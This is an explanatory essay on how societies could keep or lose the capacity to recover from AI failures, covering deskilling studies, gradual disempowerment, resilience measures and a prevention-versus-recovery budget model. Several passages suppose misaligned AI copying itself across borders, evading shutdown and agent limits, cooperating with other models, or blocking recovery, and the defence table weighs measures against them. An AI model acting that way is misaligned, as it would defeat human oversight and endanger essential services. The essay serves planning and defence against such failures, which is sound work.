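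A government can rehearse its response to weaker systems. It can work out now who has the authority to cut the power to a data centre, how that person will receive the order if the internet is down, and which hospitals the power cut would leave without computers. It can then run the drill with an ordinary program in place of the AI. If officials wait until a rogue AI has begun to copy itself, it may spread to another country before they settle these questions.

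## Can the capacity to recover be lost without a crisis?

A government can safely cut power to a data centre only if hospitals can manage without its computers. Today's staff may remember how to work from paper lists, but some retire each year, and newcomers who have always had an AI scheduler may never learn. If hospitals lose this skill, the action time *A* in the timing condition *D* + *A* < *T* grows before any failure has started.

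Recovery capacity can therefore be a slow variable, like the phosphorus in a lake's mud. It includes staff skills, manual fallbacks, independent institutions and the public's influence over those in power. All of these can shrink while daily performance improves. Suppose an AI scheduler gets 98 per cent of operations started on time but fails on one day in a thousand. On those days, staff working by hand start 90 per cent on time, so the long-run average is 97.99 per cent. If the staff lose practice and can start only 30 per cent on time, the average falls to 97.93 per cent. A manager who watches the average will not notice the decline in skill, although a week-long outage would now be a disaster.

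The same gap in measurement exists on a much larger scale. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that AI companies' usage records cover millions of conversations but show only what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. Experiments do measure unaided skill, but with about a thousand participants at most. Fan thinks this matters because education has been society's main way of recovering from technological change. When machines displaced workers, the next generation learned different skills. Fan says that nobody is measuring whether AI has damaged this process across whole populations, but does not claim that it has.

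### What happens to unaided skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, according to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

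The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate and cannot explain its fall. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and the study included too few examinations to follow each doctor separately.

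A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
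|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not clearly helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

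Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors were therefore more like staff on the first day of an outage, and the Norwegians more like staff weeks or months into one. If both results are right, unaided skill drops at first and returns with practice. That recovery would help in a long outage but not in a one-day emergency. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

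Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems but lost it without warning for the last three. They solved 57 per cent of those three, compared with 74 per cent for people who never had it. AI could help weaker participants reach the minimum score for inclusion, so the AI group may have kept more of them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap narrowed to 71 against 77 per cent. In this second experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65 per cent and those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent, though participants chose how to use it.

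These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and the comparison group had done more of the work themselves. The experiments therefore show the effect of missed practice rather than the loss of an existing skill. Other results vary with how the AI helps. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which an ordinary AI tutor lowered later unaided exam scores by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. In another experiment, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores.

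*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a much larger, non-randomized study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After they adopted AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. A school that looked only at homework would have thought its students were doing better.

A profession can lose a skill because newcomers never learn it, as well as because existing members stop practising it. Suppose 3,000 specialists, spread evenly over 30-year careers, can do a task without AI, and their profession stops teaching it. A hundred retire each year, so 2,000 remain after ten years and none after thirty. As long as some remain, they can teach others. After that, the profession would have to work the skill out again from manuals and recordings. Research on trainees is therefore especially important, but there is little of it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted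 Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials in which AI helped these doctors find more adenomas, and identifies their performance without AI after training as the priority question for future research.

### From lost skills to lost influence

To recover from a large failure, a society also needs institutions that can act and a public that can make them act. Three accounts describe how AI could gradually weaken both.

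The first is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
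4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI can pursue those results more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet even their basic needs.

Society can lose its capacity to recover without any AI system rebelling or malfunctioning. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry might do it to save money. Meanwhile, the economy may grow quickly, crime may fall and public services may improve. Workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which that share falls towards zero. People in that future still get richer, through investments or government payments, but they have less and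 less say in what the economy is for.

In the second account, accumulative existential risk, repeated harm reduces society's capacity to recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a single superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. In accumulative risk, many AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The damage spreads to other parts through particular connections, the separate harms make one another worse, and society becomes less able to correct itself. Eventually, a shock that it could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

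Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, fake media have destroyed trust, badly secured household devices have given attackers a way in, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

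One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Most of the economies that COVID-19 disrupted did recover, and the scenario gives no reason why survivors of a collapse could not rebuild.

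The third account concerns threats that weaken the ability to respond to them. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* gives the examples of HIV, which destroys the immune system that would fight it, and a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The essay distinguishes three capacities that a threat can weaken: reasoning capacity (the ability to notice a problem and work out what to do), implementation capacity (the ability to do it), and coordination capacity (the ability to act together).

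Such a spiral can look misleading, as in this invented example. Suppose a gang of 100 grows by a fifth each year through recruitment. The police arrest 25 members in the first year, but bribes and threats then reduce arrests by three each year. The gang shrinks to 95, then 92, then 91, so the police seem to be winning. In the fourth year, they arrest only 16 members while the gang recruits 18, and it grows from then on. If the city had held arrests at 19 a year from the third year, that would have been just enough to keep the gang shrinking. If it waits another year to stop the decline, when the gang is at its smallest, it holds arrests at 16, which is too few to offset recruitment.

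The essay calls this point the critical threshold and argues that it usually comes well before the final defeat. It also suggests that most existential risk, including most of the risk from AI, works this way, but offers no rigorous argument for that.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulative risk | Disempowerment spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reduces the capacity to recover? | Useful AI that replaces people | Many separate harms | The threat itself |
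| What might people see meanwhile? | Growth and better services | A series of crises that each seem manageable | A threat that may seem under control |
| Does it need a final shock? | No | Yes | No |
| How does it end? | People lose their influence, perhaps in comfort | Society collapses | The threat outgrows the response |

The three can combine. A country that has replaced most of its engineers with AI has fewer people to respond to a cyberattack, which may also cut the communications they need. But the three call for different kinds of vigilance, because people may see only good news during gradual disempowerment, while repeated crises give them a reason to investigate.

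### When a bad regime is resilient

A ruler who seized power could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might disobey, but a democracy might also gradually stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A state that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could depend on its citizens much less and be much less accountable to them, and it might be able to break up protests before they grew.

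In the ecological sense, this state would be highly resilient, because it could absorb strikes, protests and perhaps even elections without fundamentally changing. Measures meant to increase resilience could strengthen it further. Suppose a country pays welfare benefits through an AI system. After an outage, the government adds duplicate data centres and automatic restarts, and rules that no single official may switch the system off. Payments become more reliable. Later, a court finds that the system wrongly rejects thousands of claims. Officials cannot quickly replace it, because the government closed the offices that used to do the work, so the country has become less able to recover from the system's errors even though outages are now easier to fix.

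Some remedies for gradual disempowerment move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues want people to gain influence over the state at the same time, for example through faster and more representative democratic processes. They don't reject redistribution, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment as a whole.

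They don't show that such a regime would last forever, and it could fall in the same ways as one that began with a seizure of power. But if people had lost their influence, they would have to wait for it to fall and hope that what followed was better.

### Would people notice and push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe changes that reinforce each other and push society towards disaster, but leave out the feedback that would create serious opposition. Real societies contain unions, parties, courts and angry voters. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly set off mass resistance long before AI was powerful enough to disempower anyone. Jedlička expects paths that branch, reverse or jump rather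 than a steady decline.

This is a strong objection to treating the scenarios as forecasts. But both accounts allow for some resistance. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect some people to resist and lose out to competitors who don't. The disagreement is about how strong resistance would be, which depends partly on when it comes. Workers can win a strike against automation while their employer still needs them, but a strike ten years later may achieve nothing. Resistance is also not the same as recovery, because it can do damage of its own. Jedlička thinks conflicts provoked by people's expectations of AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

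Medicine provides some evidence that institutions notice dependence early. The British Society of Echocardiography's *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* warns heart specialists that relying too heavily on AI can weaken their judgement. European endoscopists have a curriculum for using AI safely. Zhou's hospital tried an AI tool for three months, found that it did not improve detection, and stopped using it. But these professions have strong traditions of measuring their own work, and most accounts of slow loss are about tools that work well, which are much harder to give up.

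AI also adds capacity. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Doctors using AI found cancer in 6.4 women per thousand, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. The effect on recovery depends on how the hospital uses the time saved. If it keeps all its doctors, it has spare staff for an emergency, but if it cuts their number by 44 per cent, it will have little more than half the readers it needs when the AI fails, even if none of them has lost any skill.

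All three accounts are weakest on permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower humanity, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI, have alternatives to it, and run institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes existential only if every realistic way back disappears, and no one has shown that this would happen. If anything, the colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people can regain a skill fairly quickly, but they provide no evidence about a profession that has stopped teaching the skill or a public that has lost its influence over the state.

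### Protecting recovery before anything fails

If a society can lose its capacity to recover without a crisis, people who put recovery first have to protect that capacity before anything fails, which is a form of prevention. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* recommends doing this early, by containing small problems quickly and strengthening the ability to respond to many kinds of threats. People who put preventing irreversible failures first also have reason to protect the capacity to recover, because a recoverable failure can become irreversible if nobody is able to carry out the recovery anymore.

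This agreement is uncomfortable for supporters of resilience who object to restricting AI before anyone has demonstrated harm. Requiring hospitals to keep enough staff who can work without AI would be a mild restriction of this kind. It would apply to systems that are useful and work as intended, and current evidence does not prove that the loss it guards against is happening.

Having doctors practise without AI also puts some patients at risk. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If doctors did one examination in ten without AI, they would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients for every thousand examinations. Those patients would bear the risk now so that others might be safer in an outage that may never come. There may be safer ways to practise. A doctor could look first and then switch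 the AI on for a second look. This would take more time, but the experiments with hints suggest that people learn more when they do the thinking themselves.

How soon society must act depends on how it could restore the capacity. A hospital whose experienced doctors are out of practice can test how well they work unaided each year and act if their performance declines. A profession whose last teachers are about to retire cannot wait for proof of decline, because by then nobody may be left who can teach. Public influence over a state is more like the second case, because people who have lost it may be unable to demand it back.

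## What builds recovery capacity, and can it be measured?

A recovery strategy would mostly pay for ordinary emergency preparation, such as plans, drills, spare equipment and people who know how to use it. Governments and companies already use many of these measures against power cuts, epidemics and cyberattacks. A measure can help meet the timing condition *D* + *A* < *T* by shortening detection (*D*) or action (*A*), or by lengthening the time before remedies stop working (*T*). It can also limit the harm people suffer in the meantime.

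### How each measure helps

Incident reporting shortens *D* for everyone except the first victim. If an AI agent breaks into one company and the company explains how, others can look for the same signs the next day. Jackson suggests also collecting reports from the public, as the American anti-terrorism campaign "See Something, Say Something" does. Tips to that campaign varied in accuracy and value, but AI could now help sort such tips.

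A response plan shortens *A* if it names who has the authority to act. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who can cut the power to a data centre when an agent inside it is disrupting the water supply. Jackson wants states and cities to settle this beforehand, so that officials don't have to negotiate with the owners while the damage spreads. Legal authority may not be enough, because one data centre can run many customers' systems and the operator may be unable to tell which one is causing the trouble. Operators therefore need tools that identify and stop a single system. Without them, stopping the agent may require shutting down other customers' systems too, such as a hospital's.

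Failures that cross borders raise the same problem on a larger scale. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian organisations assigned a lead agency to each kind of relief work, such as shelter or health, so that nobody has to decide who is in charge during the next disaster. Supporters of crisis preparedness complain that AI governance concentrates on prevention and has no equivalent. They want standard incident reports, regular joint drills, and a contact in each government who can be reached day and night. They also want governments to check whether their emergency powers cover AI systems. Such powers need limits, because a ruler with the authority to shut down a country's AI systems could use it against political opponents.

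The ability to operate without AI limits the harm from a failure while others fix the fault. Jackson wants power and water companies to be able to return to manual or older systems, and emergency services to have communications that don't depend on AI, even though such fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain. An organisation's fallback works only while its staff still have the skills to use it. A person who lets an AI agent manage their money can similarly keep a second account that the agent can't reach, so that they can still pay their bills if the agent empties the first.

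Using several suppliers limits how much fails at once. Suppose 20 hospitals use one company's scheduling system, which fails on one day in a hundred. If they instead split equally among four independent suppliers that are just as reliable, each hospital still loses its schedule on one day in a hundred, and the chance that at least one supplier fails on a given day rises to about 4 per cent. But the chance that all 20 hospitals lose their schedules on the same day falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. When a supplier fails, usually only five hospitals are affected, and the other 15 can take their urgent patients. The benefit disappears if all four suppliers rent the same AI model and that model fails.

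Limits on what agents may do can lengthen *T*. One of Jackson's examples is an agent that mistakenly orders a part thousands of times instead of once. If it places 5,000 orders an hour and staff notice after two hours, they have 10,000 orders to cancel. If the system accepts only 20 orders an hour, they have 40.

Faster software repair is mostly prevention. If an attacker needs one day to turn a published fix into an attack, and a water company takes 30 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for 29 days. Installing it in three days would cut the exposure to two days.

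DNA screening is another form of prevention. A supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is before making the DNA. Suppliers have to update their software as new kinds of dangerous sequence appear, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest using AI for those updates.

Stocks and backups let an organisation outlast a failure or undo some of the damage. A hospital with fuel for a week can get through a five-day power cut. A backup has to be out of the failed system's reach. It also has to be older than the failure, because restoring a copy made after an agent broke in may restore the agent too. If an intrusion can go unnoticed for seven months, as one of Anthropic's incidents did, a company that keeps backups for only 30 days may have no clean copy.

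### Building resilience before the dependence

In December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, an agenda for AI in critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that power grids, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, which itself needs electricity, water, data centres and communications. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in during a failure or reverse course afterwards.

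Pendleton and colleagues mainly argue that governments and companies should apply established methods for reducing the risks of new technology now, while heavy investment in AI can still cover the cost. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the same is happening with AI, but that the consequences could be worse. A faulty AI model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a water utility may cut off the water supply. If governments and companies wait until infrastructure depends on AI, reversing course may become prohibitively expensive. That would be a form of hysteresis, since removing the dependence would cost far more than avoiding it. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky also wants operators to map the systems that AI relies on, strengthen them and test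 whether a fault in one part would bring down the rest.

Others want the US government to take the lead. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), which draws on four meetings with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity, argues that keeping essential services running should become a central aim of American AI security policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, argues that AI meets the government's tests for critical infrastructure, partly because disruption to it could badly damage security, the economy or public health. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) says this status would give the sector access to federal help, with the government's cybersecurity agency in charge. But choosing a lead agency may be difficult, because other departments already have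 large roles in AI policy.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson's paper for RAND argues that a country should invest in resilience out of self-interest. It starts from Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complicated system, two small faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that each quickly affects the next with little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. AI agents add complexity and speed, so Jackson thinks damaging AI accidents are inevitable.

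If so, the country that gains most from AI may not be the one that develops it first, because accidents use up some of the gains. Jackson illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5 per cent lower accident costs. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 for each year it has the technology, and accidents cost the leader 90 a year, leaving a net gain of 10. Accidents then cost the latecomer 85.5, leaving 14.5. If the latecomer starts five years after the leader, its total net gains overtake the leader's about 11 years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader 102 a year, the leader loses 2 every year while the latecomer gains about 3.

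This result depends on accident costs being close to the benefits. If accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the latecomer saves 0.5 and would need about 900 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI does little damage. The illustration also leaves out what the latecomer spends on resilience.

Companies may invest too little even if their country would benefit from more investment. A company that limits its AI agents also protects its suppliers and customers, who pay nothing for this, and a careless partner's agents can still harm it. Jackson suggests cooperation between companies, government leadership, and insurance and liability rules that reward precautions.

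Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios and says the paper is not an argument against prevention. The paper makes a good case for spending more on recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery should come first where a failure might be irreversible.

### Which measures help against misaligned AI?

Many of these proposals are mainly about accidents and attacks by people. A misaligned AI system may try to get around the same defences. Nobody has tested them against an AI system capable of taking over, so the last column here is a matter of judgement:

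| Measure | Outage | Misuse by people | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone notices the behaviour |
| Named authority to shut systems down | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, until the AI spreads beyond its reach |
| Operation without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, it makes a shutdown affordable |
| Several suppliers and models | Yes | Yes | Only if the models don't share the fault or cooperate |
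| Limits on agents' speed and access | Yes | Partly | Yes, until the AI gets around them |
| Faster software repair | Partly | Yes | Partly, since the AI may find new flaws |
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Yes | Only if the AI needs a supplier that screens |
| Stocks and offline backups | Yes | Yes | They buy time but don't stop the AI |
| Teaching people to spot fake media | No | Yes | Only if the AI relies on such fakes |
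| Insurance and compensation | Yes | Yes | Only for limited damage |
| Duplicate data centres that restart automatically | Yes | Partly | No, they may make the AI harder to stop |

The ability to operate without AI may be the most valuable of these against misaligned AI. If switching off a country's data centres would close its hospitals for weeks, officials will hesitate, and *A* will grow while they do. If the hospitals can manage for a week without AI, officials can order the shutdown on weaker evidence, and a false alarm will do less harm.

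Treating AI as critical infrastructure could help or hurt recovery. Guards, spare power supplies and backup connections protect a data centre from attackers, but they could also make it harder to isolate if a system inside has to be stopped. A government that strengthens data centres therefore needs to keep and test its own means of shutting them down.

### Who pays for resilience?

The best-known sum, $25 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, covers both a programme on curing diseases and one on AI resilience. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, says the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Neither announcement gives a separate figure for resilience, so the foundation could meet both totals while spending little on it.

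Some of its other spending is easier to trace. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, but these grants belong to the disease programme. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits through a separate community fund. None of this money should be counted as spending on resilience, and neither should the full $25 billion.

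Even a separate figure for resilience would probably overstate spending on recovery. Taylor lists three priorities for the resilience programme: AI's effects on children, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models. Model safety is mostly prevention, and the biosecurity work includes prevention as well as detecting outbreaks and reducing their harm.

Separately from the foundation, OpenAI itself has made a commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026). It promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the commitment came as the company faced scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI counts subsidised access at its normal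 price, the programme may cost the company much less than $1 billion. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* had similarly presented wider access to its biology model as a way to build resilience.

This help may be valuable to a water company with two security staff. But a developer, or a foundation tied to it, has a conflict of interest when it decides how society should adapt to the developer's products. Subsidised access can bring the developer customers and make more essential services depend on the same supplier. The developer has much less reason to pay for paper fallbacks, rival models or research into whether hospitals should adopt AI more slowly. The foundation is legally separate, but that only partly removes the conflict, because the foundation gained access to much of its money through the company's restructuring and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech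 Zaremba leads its resilience programme.

The foundation already lets recipients of its community grants choose any AI tool or none, a useful safeguard that it could extend to its resilience grants. It could also publish how much it spends on measures that work without AI, and let outsiders choose some of the projects.

### Scoring a country

Someone who funds resilience needs to know whether it is improving. Gandhi and colleagues developed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework for this purpose. It groups indicators under coping capacity, adaptive capacity and vulnerability, which means the background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. They tried it on Australia, using public data about two kinds of AI misuse. Some of the results were:

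| | Chemical and biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 | 30.5% of businesses with at least 10 staff reported attacks, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | Two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held relevant training in the past year | 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub, the 19th most of any country |
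| Adaptive capacity | No requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | 15% of government bodies met required security practices in 2024 |

The trial pointed to some plausible improvements, such as larger stocks of medical supplies, DNA screening and better security in government. But some of the indicators are only loosely related to what they are meant to measure. For example, the trial used the number of developers on GitHub as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most programmers have never had to stop an attack.

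Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the results into an overall score, and they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Many of their sources rank countries against one another, which can hide weaknesses that the countries share. Australia came second in the world on one biosecurity measure with a score of only 50 per cent. It was also in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, although few of its government bodies met their own security requirements.

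An overall score could also mislead when recovery requires every part being scored, because the lowest score then matters more than the average. Suppose that restoring a hospital's power requires trained staff, a working plan and fuel. One country scores 60 out of 100 on each, while another scores 90 on staff and planning but 0 on fuel. Both average 60, but the second cannot restore the power.

The framework also leaves out loss of control. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but thought the necessary definitions were still "underdeveloped". A high score would therefore be little evidence that a country could survive the failures that most worry supporters of prevention.

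### Scoring a company

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapt the framework to companies that deploy AI agents. They use 16 indicators:

- **Vulnerability:** how widely the company deploys agents, how much the agents may do without approval, whether it presents them as workers, and which uses it forbids.
- **Coping capacity:** ways to halt agents, records of what they do, referral of risky decisions to people, and repair of any harm.
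- **Adaptive capacity:** agents' identities and permissions, public incident reports, rewards for finding flaws, risk thresholds, tests of capability, and simulated attacks by outsiders. It also includes two "transformative" indicators, defensive tools for others and controls for customers.

They tried these on Microsoft by searching 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, then reading the matches and keeping 142 relevant passages. Microsoft's documents covered agents' identities and tests of capability very well. They described tools that can block an agent's risky actions, but contained no commitment to an emergency shutdown. Coverage was generally strongest where a measure fitted the company's product strategy, and weakest where a firm commitment might cost it money, such as compensating people its agents harm. Simons and colleagues expect other companies with similar incentives to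 show similar gaps, but haven't yet compared any.

The number of passages is a poor guide to what a company has promised. Fifteen passages matched the indicator for repairing harm, but most used "remediation" in the cybersecurity sense of fixing a technical problem. Risk thresholds had the most passages, 25, yet Microsoft does not rule out deploying a model that reaches its critical level of risk. Simons and colleagues found these problems by reading the passages. They don't present the result as a score for Microsoft, and they note that a measure missing from public documents may still exist. If governments reward companies for how many indicators their documents cover, companies could improve their results just by publishing more.

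### Do the indicators predict recovery?

Neither the original framework nor its extension tests whether any indicator predicts recovery from a real shock. Simons and colleagues leave later research to check whether different people would classify the same passages the same way, and whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. For now, the indicators are useful checklists of things that might help, but they have not been shown to measure resilience.

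Indicators that look sensible may mislead. Gandhi and colleagues take much of their biological data from the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States as the best-prepared country in the world. The United States then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, partly because of its large population. One country cannot show whether the index works in general, but a country can have laboratories, plans and stockpiles and still use them badly.

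Large outages offer a better test of the indicators. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disrupted banks, airlines, police and media in Australia and caused losses of more than A$1 billion. Gandhi and colleagues mention this outage as a sign of Australia's exposure to foreign technology. The same fault hit many organisations at once, so researchers could score each one using only information from before the outage, then check whether those with higher scores restored their services sooner. They would have to allow for the size of the shock, since an organisation with ten thousand failed computers has more to repair than one with ten.

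A drill, such as a trial shutdown of a hospital's AI scheduler, measures performance more directly. The time staff take to restore service measures engineering resilience. To learn about ecological resilience, the organisers have to make the shutdown larger, perhaps going from one ward to the whole hospital and then to several hospitals, and stop when the service nears an agreed minimum. This shows how large an outage the hospitals can safely withstand, but not how they would cope if the AI system were working to prevent their recovery.

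## How should effort be divided between prevention and recovery?

A government whose hospitals do well in drills still has to decide whether to spend its next billion on more drills or on preventing dangerous AI failures. The better choice depends on how likely each kind of failure is, how often recovery would work, and how much it costs to improve prevention or recovery. A small model shows how these factors combine, although nobody knows their true values.

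### A model with three numbers

Let *R* be the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over some period, such as this century. Then

*R* = *p* × *q* + *d*,

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves a recovery phase, *q* the chance that recovery then fails for good, and *d* the chance of a failure that leaves no recovery phase. The model treats the two kinds of event as exclusive, so any one future contains at most one of them. A blackout that lasts for months would count towards *p*, and a takeover that nobody can contest from its first hour would count towards *d*.

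Here are two invented cases:

| | *p* | *q* | *d* | *R* | *R* if *q* halves | *R* if *d* halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller *d* | 10% | 20% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Larger *d* | 10% | 20% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 5% |

In both cases, failed recoveries contribute 10% × 20% = 2% to the risk. When *d* is also 2%, halving either *d* or *q* removes one percentage point of risk. When *d* is 6%, halving it removes three percentage points, while halving *q* still removes only one. If halving either takes the same effort, *d* is the better target whenever it is larger than *p* × *q*.

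Halving *d* and halving *q* are unlikely to cost the same. In the second case, three quarters of the risk comes from *d*, so if halving *d* costs three times as much as halving *q*, a dollar reduces risk equally either way. If it costs ten times as much, a dollar spent on recovery reduces risk more.

Halving *p* lowers *R* as much as halving *q* does, but *R* leaves out the harm done by a catastrophe from which society recovers. If such a catastrophe kills 50 million people on average, cutting *p* from 10 to 5 per cent saves an expected 2.5 million lives. Faster recovery may also save some of these lives, but it can't save people who die before recovery begins.

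A recoverable catastrophe can also weaken the defences against the next one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Planes normally taxi and take off on separate routes, but this airport was too crowded to keep them apart because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to it.

Preparation can also move some failures from *d* to *p*. Suppose governments prepare a reliable way to cut power to data centres, and half of the 6 per cent in *d* now leaves a recovery phase. If recovery fails in 60 per cent of those cases, they contribute 1.8 points to *R* instead of 3, and *R* falls from 8 to 6.8 per cent. The preparations reduce *d* without preventing any failures, so someone who fears *d* most may still want to fund response.

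### Splitting a budget

In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, a risk has to get through several layers of defence, so halving the chance of getting through any one layer halves the whole risk. They therefore advise planners to ask which chance they can halve the most times with the money they have. A chance close to 100 per cent is usually hard to halve. For example, little can stop the damage from a large asteroid impact from becoming global, so money does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget across the layers because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

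*R* is a sum, which gives a second reason to spread the money. Take the case where *d* is 6 per cent, and suppose the budget pays for four halvings, each at the same price:

| Halvings of *d* | Halvings of *q* | *R* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 4 | 6.1% |

The planner should use the first two halvings on *d*, which brings it down to 1.5 per cent. Failed recoveries, still at 2 per cent, are then the larger part of the risk, so the third halving should go to recovery and the fourth to *d* again. A planner with money for only two halvings should spend nothing on recovery.

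There may also be cheaper ways left to improve recovery if few people have worked on it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares research on foods that need little sunlight, which could keep people alive after a nuclear war, with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people. One of its two models gave about 98 per cent confidence that the food research would do more good per dollar at current spending, and about 84 per cent confidence for the hundred-millionth dollar.

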